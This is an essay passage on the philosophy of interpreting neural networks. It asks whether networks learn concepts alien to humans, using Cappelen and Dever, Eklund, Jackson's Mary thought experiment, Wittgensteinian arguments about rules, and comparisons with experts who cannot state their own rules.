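To show what an unfamiliar meaning could be like, they imagine a community in which people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies one crucial factor. It gives as examples some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named, or it might cut across every category people have, so that they wouldn't know what kind of thing to look for.

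Cappelen and Dever say they are mostly trying to persuade readers that such cases are possible. They give no example of a real network with a meaning that people lack. A different source of meaning also doesn't guarantee a different meaning, and anyone who claims that a system has such meanings must first show that its states mean anything at all. They imagine a man who insists that his pet rock is saying it's snowing, because that is what quartz crystals in that position mean for rocks. To avoid such claims, they suggest asking what meanings are for, such as guiding and assessing action, and whether anything in the system does a similar job.

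Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, regards unfamiliar categories as the mildest way a language can be alien. A more alien language might contain no names or descriptions, or have sentences that aren't true or false. Eklund thinks such languages are possible, mainly because he finds no good argument against them, but he warns that a language can look more alien than it is. For example, a language might have "mortal senile wise" as a complete sentence, but that sentence could mean that something is mortal, senile and wise.

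For a network that sorts pictures, the mild kind matters most. Eklund compares such categories to "grue", which people can define with the word "or". A feature could mean "striped in dim light, or spotted in bright light", and anyone could learn that. If the definition had 10,000 such clauses, nobody could hold it in mind, although every clause would be familiar. An alien concept of this kind would be a rule that is too long.

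Cappelen and Dever are fairly hopeful about communication. They suggest looking for the nearest human counterpart to the system's concept. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so their meanings differ slightly, but someone who confused them would still communicate well enough. They also suggest adopting the system's concept by introducing a word for it, such as "gloobish". But if "gloobish" just means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", people can use the word without learning anything about the feature. They need the word to mean the feature itself, and nobody knows exactly what it would take for people to borrow a meaning from a machine.

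### Knowing a colour without seeing it

The growers who see only in grey can define "red" as "whatever makes the meter respond", which is like the easy definition of "gloobish". By studying light, they can learn that red things reflect mostly long wavelengths, why unripe fruit doesn't, and which lamps will make the meter give a false reading, but they still can't see red.

| | Sees red | Knows when something is red | Knows what redness is |
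| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child with ordinary sight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Growers with a meter | No | Yes | No |
| Growers with a meter and a theory of light | No | Yes | Yes |

The last entry is controversial. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red is like, so Jackson concluded that not all facts are physical. Others think she gains only the ability to recognise and imagine red.

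Explaining a network doesn't depend on who is right. To understand why the network classifies one fruit as ripe and another as unripe, the growers need to know which property it responds to, when that property occurs and how it affects the answer. How red looks makes no difference to the network's arithmetic. Biologists can likewise study the colours that only birds see without knowing how those colours look.

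With an alien concept, by contrast, people would always be like the growers who have only a meter. They could detect the property but never find out what it is. Those growers can't tell from their own situation whether anyone will later develop a theory of light.

### Is there a rule to find?

Another view is that it is a mistake to look for a rule behind a network's use of words. Demichelis (2024) draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to defend this view in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, an essay that appeared in English in 2026. Demichelis argues that people learn words from examples, and that no rule fully settles how to apply a word, because each rule needs another rule to interpret it, and so on without end. Networks also learn from examples, so Demichelis concludes that it is a mistake to ask for the rule by which a network calls one thing a cat and another a dog.

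People who use the word "man" correctly can't define it without exceptions. Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, until Diogenes brought him a plucked rooster, which also fit the definition. Similarly, if researchers fail to define what a network's "cat" feature detects, the feature may be no stranger than the ordinary concept of a cat.

But the conclusion goes too far. Wittgenstein's regress is about rules that tell someone how to use a word correctly. Here, a decision rule is what the network does, and the weights determine that for every possible picture without any need for interpretation. A network that learns only from examples can also still learn a short rule, as the modular addition network did.

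Demichelis also says that it makes no sense to ask why one unit gives a certain result and how this affects a decision. But researchers have answered that question for the circuit that closes brackets in Python code, and predicted the circuit's mistakes. The argument is more convincing against expecting a complete and unambiguous account of how a large network uses everyday words. Demichelis still insists that these limits are no reason to stop trying, because people whom such systems treat unfairly are owed an explanation, even a partial one.

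### Experts who can't state their rules

People already trust many experts who can't say how they reach their judgments, such as the professionals who sort day-old chicks by sex. Peters (2024) makes a similar comparison in *Living with Uncertainty* to answer the worry that nobody can guarantee an AI system uses only relevant features when it classifies scientific data. Nobody can guarantee this for a human scientist either, because irrelevant features can influence people without their noticing. Scientists can still have good reasons to trust a colleague's classifications.

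This is a good reply to anyone who demands a full account of a network's workings before trusting any of its results. It doesn't excuse people from checking the results. Trust in experts rests partly on their records and on knowing what kinds of mistake people make, and networks make other kinds, such as calling a panda a gibbon because of changes that nobody can see. Experts also differ from one another. If two doctors each miss 5% of tumours and their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss only 0.25%. Two copies of the same network miss the same 5%, and thousands of hospitals might use it. (In practice, doctors' mistakes overlap too.)

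The comparison is also weak evidence that networks learn concepts foreign to human minds. An expert who can't state a rule still has the concepts it uses, so a rule that people can't yet put into words isn't necessarily foreign to them. Researchers found the chick sorters' cue without being able to look inside the sorters' heads, as people can with a network, and the cue proved easy to teach.
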